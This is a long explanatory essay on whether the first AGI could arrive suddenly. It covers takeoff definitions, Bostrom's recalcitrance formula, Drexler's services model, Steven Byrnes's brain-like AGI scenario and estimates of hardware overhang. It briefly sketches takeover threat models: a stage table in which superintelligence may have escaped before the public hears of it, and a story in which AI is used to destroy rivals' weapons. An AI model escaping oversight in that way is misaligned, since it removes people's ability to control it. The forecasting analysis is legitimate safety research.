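# The chance that the first AGI arrives suddenly, and what that would look like

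## What the question asks and how to state it precisely

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence goes further and reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. Forecasters have disagreed since at least the 2000s about how the first AGI will arrive. Many expect a long series of increasingly capable systems, each helping researchers build its successors and make them safe. Others see a real chance that AGI will arrive abruptly, with earlier, narrower AI having done little to help build it or make it safe. In the best-known version of this scenario, someone finds a learning algorithm like the human brain's and runs it on hardware far better than a brain.

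Before estimating the probability that the first AGI arrives suddenly, a forecaster has to define "suddenly" precisely enough that a judge could later decide whether it happened. Without a precise definition, two people can agree that AGI will arrive suddenly while expecting quite different events.

### Jumps, speeds and dates

People sometimes use "sudden arrival" to mean a discontinuity, a jump ahead of the past trend that researchers measure in years of progress at the earlier rate. Others mean a very fast rate of change with no break in the curve, and some just mean that AGI comes soon. Suppose a single score measured the ability of AI systems, with AGI at 100. Each of the following imaginary histories has one of these features without the other two.

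| History | Path of the score | Size of jump | Most gained in a year of ordinary progress | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Starts at 40, gains 1 point a year up to 80, then gains 20 points overnight from one discovery | 20 years of progress | 1 point | Year 40 |
| Fast rate | Starts at 40, gains 1 point a year up to 70, then gains 2, 4, 8 and 16 points in successive years | None | 16 points | Year 34 |
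| Early date | Starts at 95, gains 1 point a year | None | 1 point | Year 5 |

In the fast-rate history, progress speeds up without any visible leap. Once the acceleration is under way, each month adds about 6% more than the month before, and the last year brings as much progress as sixteen years used to. Safety researchers have some warning but very little time. In the jump history, they have four decades to work but no warning of the jump, and the systems they studied at 80 points may have little in common with the one that reaches 100. In the early-date history, people have only five years, but nothing in those years surprises them. A forecast that AGI is close is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that it will arrive suddenly.

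### Measuring a takeoff

Forecasters use the word "takeoff" for the period between AI that is clearly on the way to AGI and AI that is far more capable than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts notes that this scheme has a gap because the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

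Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one, and so on.) The four years have to end before the one year begins. Otherwise any growing economy would pass, because output also doubles over any four-year interval that contains a one-year doubling. The test follows from Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) for expecting a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so someone will build it first, and that it would already transform the economy.

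Even the "slow" outcome would require much faster growth than the world has now. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) projects 3.0% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, and at 3% doubling takes more than 23 years. AI Impacts looked for past periods in which growth had broken Christiano's pattern and found exceptions only before 3000 BC. Even so, when Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) put Christiano's wording to forecasters, the 221 who had answered by April 2025 together gave the slow outcome only a 57% chance.

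World output is a late indicator, however. The essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up so little of the economy that overall growth hardly changes until AI is about to dominate. In an invented example, AI starts at 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth is then about 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, 12% in the third and 44% in the fourth. The first one-year doubling begins after roughly three years and eight months, about half a year before any four-year doubling is complete. By Christiano's test that is a fast takeoff, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout.

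Other researchers use different measures. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. She describes a fast view, in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback also has to wait for machines to take over the physical work of making AI, and the transformation takes years.

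Davidson's kind of measure seems the most useful for judging whether earlier AI helped to make AGI safe, because a safety researcher can use a capable system the day it exists, long before it affects world output figures.

### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom also proposed a formula for what sets the pace:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, whether people supply it or the system does. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount.

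If human researchers supply a constant effort O and recalcitrance R stays the same, intelligence I rises at a constant rate. If the system does the work itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence (O = aI), growth becomes exponential and intelligence doubles every 0.69R/a units of time. If each gain also makes the next one easier, so that R = b/I, then dI/dt = (a/b)I². The solution to this equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In practice, growth speeds up until something outside the equation, such as the supply of chips, limits it.

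Recalcitrance can also fall sharply for a while without any increase in research effort. If finding one missing idea makes it a hundred times lower for part of the path to AGI, the same effort achieves in a year what would otherwise have taken a century, which looks like a jump on a chart of the whole field.

Bostrom's formula is useful for identifying what people disagree about. People who expect AI to speed up its own development are making a claim about optimization power (O), while those who expect a single great discovery are making one about recalcitrance (R). The formula can't predict a date, because Bostrom gave no unit of intelligence and nobody can measure recalcitrance in advance.

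### Three ways AGI could pre-empt its helpers

AI-assisted development is the use of existing AI, short of AGI, to build later AI and make it safe. A forecaster who gives AGI some chance of pre-empting it could have any of three events in mind:

1. AGI comes before AI tools can help with AI research at all.
2. Useful tools exist, but AGI comes by another algorithm to which their help hardly applies.
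3. The tools help to build AGI, but the last stretch goes too fast for anyone to use them on safety.

Events have ruled out the first. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) lists work from 2017 in which software was already searching for better training settings, learning rules and neural network designs, and AI now does a growing share of AI research.

The second event is the new-algorithm route, in which AGI uses a learning method unlike that of today's large language models. Developers first train those models to predict text, then adjust them with further training. The standard example of a new method is the brain-like algorithm. To decide whether this event had happened, a judge would have to establish where the first AGI's learning method came from and how much existing AI had helped to find and develop it. If an AI research assistant discovers the new algorithm itself, existing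 AI did help, so the case doesn't count as the second event. It counts as the third if what follows is too quick for safety work, and as neither if it is not. This rule keeps the two events from overlapping, so a forecaster can add their probabilities.

The third event is the abrupt form of a self-improvement route, in which today's kind of AI automates AI research and so leads to AGI or superintelligence. It can happen without a jump, but defining it requires a standard for "too fast". Calendar time is a poor standard, because systems that compress years of AI research into weeks could in principle do the same for safety research. The event therefore happens only if safety work speeds up much less than other AI research. That might be because safety work depends on slow human judgement and long trials, or because developers use nearly all of their AI labour to make systems more capable.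 Developers choose how to use that labour, so this event is harder to forecast from technical facts alone than the discovery of an algorithm.

### Drexler's gradual alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argues against picturing advanced AI as a single mind that rewrites itself. He starts instead from what AI developers produce, which is services such as translation, image recognition and web search. He argues that research and development can become a set of services too. Advances in AI allow people to automate human tasks piece by piece, and the parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks. So people will be able to automate those parts as well, step by step, until the services include developing new services.

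General ability then belongs to the whole collection, and no single system in it has to be an AGI acting on its own behalf. Development stays separate from use. A translation system, for example, doesn't need the machinery that built it, and engineers can test a finished product at length before release. Drexler thought that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than such services and would therefore come later, when superintelligent-level help for restraining it was already available.

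Drexler's alternative is gradual in the sense that nothing pre-empts the helpers, but it need not be slow. Drexler expected that the basic technology could improve quickly and that these improvements could lead to further improvements.

The argument depends on the words "piece by piece". Drexler granted that fundamental innovations, and the choice of where an automated search should look, would depend on human insight for some time. Someone who believes in the new-algorithm route can accept almost everything else and reply that AGI still requires such an insight. Drexler's forecast of automated research has since held up better than his emphasis on many focused services, given that one large language model now translates, writes software and solves research-level mathematics problems.

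### If AGI is already here

Some people think the first AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". At the same briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither executive offered a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

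Four scholars at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in *Nature* that current language models are AGI. As Erika Johnson of the university reports it, their standard is the breadth and depth of a competent individual, since no single person masters every field, and they distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser separates generality from level of ability, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. A pocket calculator is superhuman at one narrow task, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) cite this definition in *The Myth of AGI*, but argue that the term has no precise meaning.

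Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by years depending on the question's wording. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one.

If Astra or an earlier language model was the first AGI, then AGI did not arrive suddenly. It came from a familiar method that companies had been improving in public for years, and no unknown algorithm got there first. The worry about suddenness would then apply to a later threshold, because a new algorithm could still suddenly surpass the existing AGI, and the last stretch of progress to superintelligence could still be too fast for safety work to keep up.

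Cotra warns that comparing forecasts that define AGI differently can mislead, because a milder definition makes the takeoff look longer. If superintelligence arrives in January 2030, an observer who dated AGI to September 2026 will record a takeoff of more than three years, while one who waited for a system able to do nearly all intellectual work may record three months. The stricter definition is better for judging a sudden arrival, since it leaves open whether the arrival is sudden and measures from an ability that matters for control, when AI could take over the work of the people trying to make it safe.

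## How a brain-like algorithm could produce AGI within months

The most detailed account of AGI arriving through a new algorithm is *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) by Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. Byrnes describes a small group that uses a handful of chips to take an obscure line of research from its first impressive result to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a week. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden takeoff.)

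### One algorithm for the whole cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people use to see, hear, speak and plan. In the 2004 book *On Intelligence*, Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposed that every part of the cortex runs the same procedure. In his memory-prediction framework, each region stores sequences of past patterns and uses them to predict its next input. People notice when their door handle is an inch lower than usual, for example, because the cortex has predicted where their hand will touch it. A region sends a short summary to the regions above it when it predicts correctly, and otherwise passes up the unexpected input. The higher regions therefore handle longer and more abstract sequences, and they send their own predictions back down.

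If Hawkins was right, the cortex uses the same procedure for seeing and speaking, and the two differ mainly in the input it receives. Anyone who worked out that procedure would then have most of a general intelligence, whereas earlier researchers had built separate programs for vision and speech.

Byrnes also thinks of the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns during life. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories about the layers contradict one another, and the simulations built from them are toy models.

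A predictive model doesn't do anything by itself. Something has to choose between actions, and Byrnes goes beyond Hawkins in describing what does. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026) describes the brain as combining large-scale learning, in the cortex for example, with specific reflexes that evolution supplied. According to Byrnes's *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), the brain chooses actions by reinforcement learning and planning. In reinforcement learning, a system does more of what has been rewarded and less of what has been punished. In planning, it searches its model of the world for an action with a good predicted result. Byrnes gave an example in an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates. People who burn a hand on the stove learn not to touch it through reinforcement learning. They are planning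 when they work out that oven mitts would let them pick up the pot anyway.

Language models instead get most of their ability by imitating human text. They learn to predict how a text continues, then output that prediction. Byrnes points out that people can't imitate this way, because to copy a sound, a person first has to work out how to move their larynx. A person who hears a remark they don't understand will usually ask what it means, whereas a model trained on that remark becomes more likely to produce it in the same context.

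This difference affects how abruptly a system becomes useful. Even an early language model is useful, because it absorbs a great deal of human knowledge from text. Byrnes thinks imitation also limits such a model, since it offers no clear way to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, more like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For most of its development, the brain-like system would do nothing that a language model couldn't do better. Whatever finally brought it to human-level understanding would then take it further with little extra work.

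A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputed the comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and programmers got decent play much earlier by adding human games and rules of thumb. The commenter argued that programmers could likewise train an unfinished brain-like system on human text to get something useful sooner. Byrnes replied that such a system would be no better than a language model, and that he expects a sudden rise only beyond that level. Nobody can test this without the algorithm, but companies would have a strong commercial reason to try the approach. If it worked even moderately well, progress would be more gradual.

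### From toy models to superintelligence

Byrnes places the world today in a first stage, in which researchers build toy models and post papers and code online. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away, but added that nobody knows. Late in this stage, the method might beat a few benchmarks and have a profitable niche, such as in robotics, but most AI researchers would still ignore it.

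The next stage begins when the method does something clearly relevant to AGI, which for Byrnes could mean helping with AI research, opening up a huge new market, or even just being visibly intelligent. From that point, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research and development, which fifteen people could finish within two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research and, by his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

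Byrnes puts the gap at 0 to 2 years of calendar time. A gap of zero would mean that a single training run passes both thresholds, perhaps within the same week.

Such short times require training that is quick and needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that roughly one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch, though that might take many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. Taking GPT-4 as the standard, that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP (arithmetic operations). Ten H100s at full speed perform about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in two weeks, so the two guesses roughly agree.

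The speed of learning is harder to reconcile with two weeks. Byrnes assumes that the AI would learn at least a hundred times as fast as a person, partly because many copies could learn in parallel. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten twenty years of growing up to about ten weeks. Shortening it to two weeks would require learning about 520 times as fast as a person.

The resulting superintelligence would be very good at figuring things out, but it would not know everything at the start. For example, it might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first. After a day of reading and experiments, equivalent to months or years of human thought, it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

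Byrnes doubts that anyone would deploy the system before this point. The developers' computing bills would be so small that they would have little need for early revenue, and their engineers would do better to make obvious improvements than to prepare the current version for customers. Safety or ethical worries might also delay a release. He isn't sure that the developers would even use the system much themselves before it became superintelligent. But he thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

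Byrnes presents all these numbers as guesses. The figure of 0 to 30 person-years matters most and comes mainly from his belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core. If the core consists of twenty separate inventions, each as hard as the last, the second stage could take decades even with very cheap hardware.

### Why self-improvement is optional

In many older stories of a sudden takeoff, an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code, getting better at it each time. Byrnes's scenario doesn't need this step. In terms of Bostrom's relation, he expects recalcitrance to be low once researchers have the right kind of algorithm, so an ordinary team making an ordinary effort would progress very fast. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, improving AI is hard and gets harder, and progress is fast only because AI systems supply an enormous and growing amount of research labour.

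Going from human level to far beyond it doesn't require a better algorithm either, though it would require more chips or more efficient use of existing ones. Byrnes told Shapira that if a human-level AI is possible, so is one that runs a hundred times faster, and so are a million of them in constant communication.

Byrnes expects that AI would become good at AI research along the way, and that this could shorten the last part of the process. But he argues that by then the same general ability would make it good at everything else too, so the important transition would already be over.

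### What people would see at each stage

Byrnes says a lot about what the researchers and the public would notice. The entries below for companies and governments mostly follow from his figures.

| Stage | Researcher on the team | Rival company | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models, for years | Small demonstrations; components that do little on their own | Papers that don't improve its language models | Ordinary academic research | News about language models |
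| First impressive result | A system that teaches itself unfamiliar subjects; many obvious improvements to try | Nothing, or a paper that it can start copying at once | A computing bill too small to stand out | Nothing, or one more demonstration |
| Final development, 0 to 2 years | Large gains from one short training run to the next | Rumours, or a race that it has joined | Perhaps a warning from an insider | Life much as before |
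| Superintelligence | A system that understands more than the team does | A competitor that it can't match | An emergency with no plan to meet it | The first real news, possibly after the system has escaped |

Byrnes expects that by the time a brain-like algorithm produces AGI, chips will be better and language models will be cheaper and far more common. People would take these models for granted and complain about them. He also predicted in 2025 that companies would use the term "AGI" until it became meaningless marketing. Greg Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era" in 2026 fits that prediction.

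The rival company's column depends on a comparison between aircraft and rockets from the Shapira interview. A new heat tile for spacecraft does nothing to improve aeroplanes. In the same way, Byrnes argues, a component of a brain-like algorithm may not improve language models, and companies that judge it by that standard will dismiss it. He may be right, but a useless idea wouldn't improve language models either, so during the toy-model stage an outsider has no good way to distinguish research that is close to AGI from research that won't lead to it.

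The later stages are easier to test. If a brain-like system did useful but mediocre intellectual work for five years while hundreds of researchers tried to improve it, Byrnes would have been wrong about the person-years needed. If a system became useful only after training runs costing billions of dollars, he would have been wrong about the hardware needed.

Some of the relevant work is well known. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* lists three labs that pursue reinforcement learning or planning: Ineffable Intelligence (run by David Silver, AlphaZero's lead researcher), Rich Sutton's Oak Lab and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs. It also lists Hawkins's company Numenta and Byrnes's own employer. Rival companies presumably watch people as famous as Silver and LeCun, so a breakthrough at one of their labs would probably get noticed sooner than one by an unknown academic.

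### Two shorter accounts

In 2021 lsusr, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, partly in response to an earlier post by Byrnes. The title confused readers, because computing power that already exists when the software arrives is usually called a hardware overhang. When they pointed this out, lsusr agreed that hardware was ahead of algorithms.

The post makes five predictions. Today's neural networks use data so inefficiently that no amount of scaling will make them better than the brain in every domain. The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm, and a few papers about as long and complex as Einstein's from 1905 could describe it. Once the mathematics is public, the algorithm will be running at scale within ten years. Within another ten years, a start-up will be able to afford a version that surpasses the smartest person alive.

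In *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021), lsusr argues that AI is held back by a lack of theory, after ruling out data, hardware and the difficulty of writing the software. Nobody knows how mammalian brains work, but a mouse brain might be enough to learn from, because lsusr sees no great difference in basic architecture between mice and people. If a handful of papers can't describe the core algorithm, lsusr predicts that nobody will build superintelligence by 2121.

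This account is close to Byrnes's on what is missing, but progress afterwards is much slower. It allows up to twenty years between the algorithm's publication and a superhuman system that a start-up can afford, which is ample time for safety research on the actual algorithm. It therefore supports the idea that an algorithm is missing much more than the idea that AGI would arrive within months.

The other account, also on LessWrong, is a short story about a fictional program called BetaStar. Its real predecessor, DeepMind's AlphaStar, played the video game StarCraft and needed a huge amount of computing. In the story, a researcher trains BetaStar on a single AI chip in under a month, and it beats the world's best player while making half as many actions per minute. It combines transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, with the kind of search that chess programs have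 used for decades. Experts immediately see that the method will work on almost anything, and a worldwide race begins to scale it up. OpenAI announces a system with the intelligence of a five-year-old, and a week later Google has one at the level of a doctoral student. The US government then uses its own version to destroy its adversaries' supercomputers and nuclear weapons.

The author thought a slower takeoff, limited by hardware, was more likely, but gave a scenario like BetaStar more than a 5% chance. The first warning sign listed with the story is a new algorithm that matches the best results on a well-studied problem with 100 to 1,000 times less computing. Experts would also see how to apply it to other real problems, and major institutions would start a crash programme to scale it up.

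Byrnes expects none of these signs to appear in time. In the BetaStar scenario, the system is a public sensation while it can still only play a game, and the largest institutions win because they have the most chips. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the method to attract little notice until it is nearly finished, and having many chips to give little advantage in building the first system.

### Secret or published, cheap or expensive

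Byrnes thinks that an already sharp takeoff would become much sharper if people learned how the algorithm worked, since any group with a few chips could try the next improvement. Outside safety researchers would at least know what they were dealing with, although they might have only weeks. If the team kept the algorithm secret, it could use its lead to go slowly and test each version, but outsiders couldn't check the work. Byrnes believes that even a well-kept secret and a long lead would provide months at best.

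The cost of the hardware would determine who could build AGI. In Part 2 of the *Algorithmic Overhang* posts, lsusr gives more than a 50% chance that the algorithm will run well enough on off-the-shelf hardware for a start-up to build a superintelligence. lsusr suggests that if it needs much more hardware than that, states might be able to restrict AGI as they restrict nuclear weapons.

AGI could arrive less suddenly if the algorithm needs a lot of compute at first. The commenter who disputed the AlphaZero comparison expects the first working version to be crude, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. A company with a big cluster could still run it, and would have a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The first brain-like systems would help to build the later ones, and the world would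 get a warning from a new and very large computing project.

Byrnes replies to this kind of argument that he can't think of anything that would hold the method back for long once it is impressive but not yet superintelligent. He also expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient early, while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run when a few months of programming could make it much shorter. This is plausible for a small academic team. But the companies that train language models already own enormous clusters, and they have often paid for a large run before anyone found a cheaper way to do it. If one of them recognised a promising method, it would probably try it at scale straight away. The low-cost version of this scenario therefore depends on the large companies continuing to overlook the method.

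Existing AI might also discover the algorithm. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way earlier research software did, but says he wouldn't much care if they did more, because the world after the discovery would be just as dangerous. Their role does affect the probability that AGI arrives before AI research assistants that could help build it, because the new-algorithm route, as defined in the previous section, excludes discoveries made by such assistants.

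### How Byrnes has restated the view

The web page for Shapira's August 2025 interview with Byrnes, *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, summarised him as arguing that language models "will plateau before becoming truly dangerous". By the time he returned to the programme in early 2026, coding agents had improved a great deal. Byrnes told Shapira that he had used the word "plateau" himself, but that it had never been the right term because it implies no improvement in any direction. He said that chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He now says that in some directions language models will never match the brain. He supposed that he would have been surprised by how much they could do if he had been forced to guess beforehand.

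Byrnes thinks language models are limited in their ability to keep building new ideas on other new ideas for a long time. He imagines millions of them in a sealed box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. People in a comparable position invented language, science and the world economy. He doubts the models could do the same, because what they work out during use stays in the context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once. Their long-term knowledge is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and he thinks open-ended invention requires a system to keep updating these with good new knowledge.

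Byrnes returned to the subject in July 2026 with *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. Companies now train their models with a good deal of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes considers its contribution large but far smaller than that of imitation, like an elephant next to Mount Everest. In his hypothetical example, imitation raises the chance of solving a task from almost zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. By his measure imitation contributes far more, although only the second step makes the model useful. Some readers objected that a small change to how a model reasons can matter more than a vast store of facts, and Byrnes largely agreed.

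In the discussion below the post, Byrnes repeated that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever", but admitted that he found it hard to turn this into concrete predictions. That is a serious weakness, because the revised claim is compatible with almost any achievement short of running a civilisation, whereas a forecast of a plateau would by now look plainly wrong. He also considered recent mathematical results by AI, chiefly one on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. He said that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand such results using concepts they already had, and that this was nothing like inventing two centuries of number theory. The distinction is real, but each new result of this kind weakens the case for the limit he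 describes.

Byrnes has hardly changed his estimate of how fast takeoff would be. He told Shapira that he expects the new kind of AI to go from almost complete obscurity to radical superintelligence in "a year or two years or less than a year". When a reader of the July post raised the speed of takeoff, Byrnes referred them to the 2025 essay, which gives a range of 0 to 2 years.

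## How much hardware would be waiting

If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI, the world already has far more hardware than the first AGI would need. AI Impacts points out in *Hardware overhang* that with such a surplus, owners could divert their chips to the new system, and one AGI would quickly become many. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AIs would stay rare.

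### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made the best-known argument about overhangs at a conference in 2010. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, starts from several AI researchers' forecast that cheap computers will exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

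Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, and *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's blog post about the talk, gives them some support. Since 1970, computers had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg suggests that AI depends on rare inventions that have to come one after another, so ten thousand researchers working for one year probably couldn't achieve more than a thousand working for ten.

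The argument then goes as follows:

1. An AI's effective intelligence grows with the hardware it gets, because more hardware allows a faster mind, a larger one or more copies.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, someone builds the first human-level AI as soon as a project can afford a big enough computer. The AI takes up nearly all of that computer. There is little room for more copies, and later growth can go only as fast as the hardware supply.
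3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving after it is good enough for a human-level AI. When the last insight arrives, many copies can run immediately.
4. People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one.

Suppose the hardware a project can afford doubles every d years, and the software arrives T years after the project could first afford to run one AGI. The project can then run 2^(T/d) copies on the first day. With a doubling every two years, a ten-year delay gives 32 copies and a twenty-year delay gives 1,024.

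Salamon (2011) similarly argues that if software is the bottleneck, the first AI might think far faster than a person from the start, because software can move to faster hardware, while a brain runs at a fixed rate.

Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition. That seems too strong. If the missing software consists of many inventions that are each useful on their own, developers would put the waiting hardware to use gradually. AGI could also be late because it needs much more computation than people expected, and then no surplus would build up. Sandberg's argument is strongest if only one key idea is missing, as Byrnes and lsusr believe.

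### Counting brains and chips

The usual estimate of the brain's computation comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of its methods starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

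After comparing this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about enough computing power to match one human brain.

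The research group Epoch AI tracks the number of such chips, converting each model to its equivalent in H100s. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which roughly 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the equivalent of about 52 million H100s would have been sold by the end of 2026, and 42 million would be running.

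Sales figures give nearly the same answer. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year, which implies around 33 million more in 2026 and a total of 53 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million by the end of 2027, and at the current rate the total will reach that a few months early.

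These numbers are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and it uses each chip's rated peak speed. The table rounds the number of chips now running to 40 million and shows how many brain-equivalents they could supply at full speed.

| Computation assumed for one brain | One million chips | OpenAI, end of 2025 (1.7 million) | World, end of 2026 (40 million) |
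|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP per second | 100 million | 170 million | 4 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 1 million | 1.7 million | 40 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 10,000 | 17,000 | 400,000 |

Uncertainty about how much computation a brain needs could change the answer by a factor of 10,000, compared with perhaps a factor of two for uncertainty about chips. If a brain needed 10²¹ FLOP per second, all the AI chips in the world could run only 40 brains, and there would be almost no overhang.

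Another estimate does not rely on the brain. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a second running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The range depends on how much text the model has to keep in view. At 35 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of speech, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million conversations at once. An AGI that needed about as much computing power as Kimi could therefore have millions of copies running straight away.

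Training would need little hardware if the new algorithm learned as efficiently as a person. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so learning for that long at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would finish in 29 days. They would take about seven hours at the low estimate of the brain's computing speed and about eight years at the high estimate, which 100,000 chips would cut to a month.

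Companies already train AI models with much more computation than a human upbringing takes. Our World in Data reports Epoch's estimate that training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which equals 940 upbringings by the central estimate for an upbringing and more than nine by the high one. If computation alone were enough, someone would have built a human-level learner by now. Either the algorithm is missing, as Byrnes says, or the comparison with a childhood leaves out something that took a lot of computation, such as evolution.

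The 29-day figure also depends on a thousand chips being able to split up one system's learning and work on the parts at the same time. A child learns many things in order, and a system that had to do the same would gain less from extra chips.

### An overhang in chess

Chess is a rare case where we can measure how much old hardware could have done with better software. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum writer hippke asked how slow a machine could be and still play that well with a modern program.

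hippke ran 10,000 simulated matches between the 2016 program Stockfish 8, slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. Limiting the number of positions that the program could examine in each game imitated slower processors. Old benchmark results then linked each playing strength to a processor speed and an approximate year. hippke put the error in the computing estimates at about 20%, and certainly below 50%, although the tests kept memory constant, which may flatter the oldest machines.

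The chess program Stockfish reached Deep Blue's level on a 486-DX4-100, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. Modern programs needed about a hundred times less computing than older ones to play at the same strength, a gain equal to about ten years of hardware progress. Programs based on neural networks did less well on slow hardware. hippke guessed that future algorithms would make 100 to 1,000 times better use of today's machines.

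So a desktop computer could have played at world-champion level three years before a supercomputer did, if anyone had known how to program it. But cheap machines never suddenly took over chess. Programmers found the improvements over two decades, and each new version was only slightly better than the last. They also needed fast computers to find them. Stockfish's developers, for example, test small changes by playing huge numbers of games. The experiment is good evidence that large overhangs exist, but we can't infer much from it about how often a single idea puts all the spare hardware to use at once.

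### Whether copying creates a jump

In a 2018 review of reasons to expect a discontinuity, AI Impacts considered two arguments that rely on spare hardware. The "deployment scaling" argument is that building one AGI takes great effort but copying it takes almost none, so the world would go quickly from no AGIs to a huge number. The "train vs. test" argument is that developing an AI takes far more computation than running it, so whoever develops the first AGI would already have enough hardware to run many copies.

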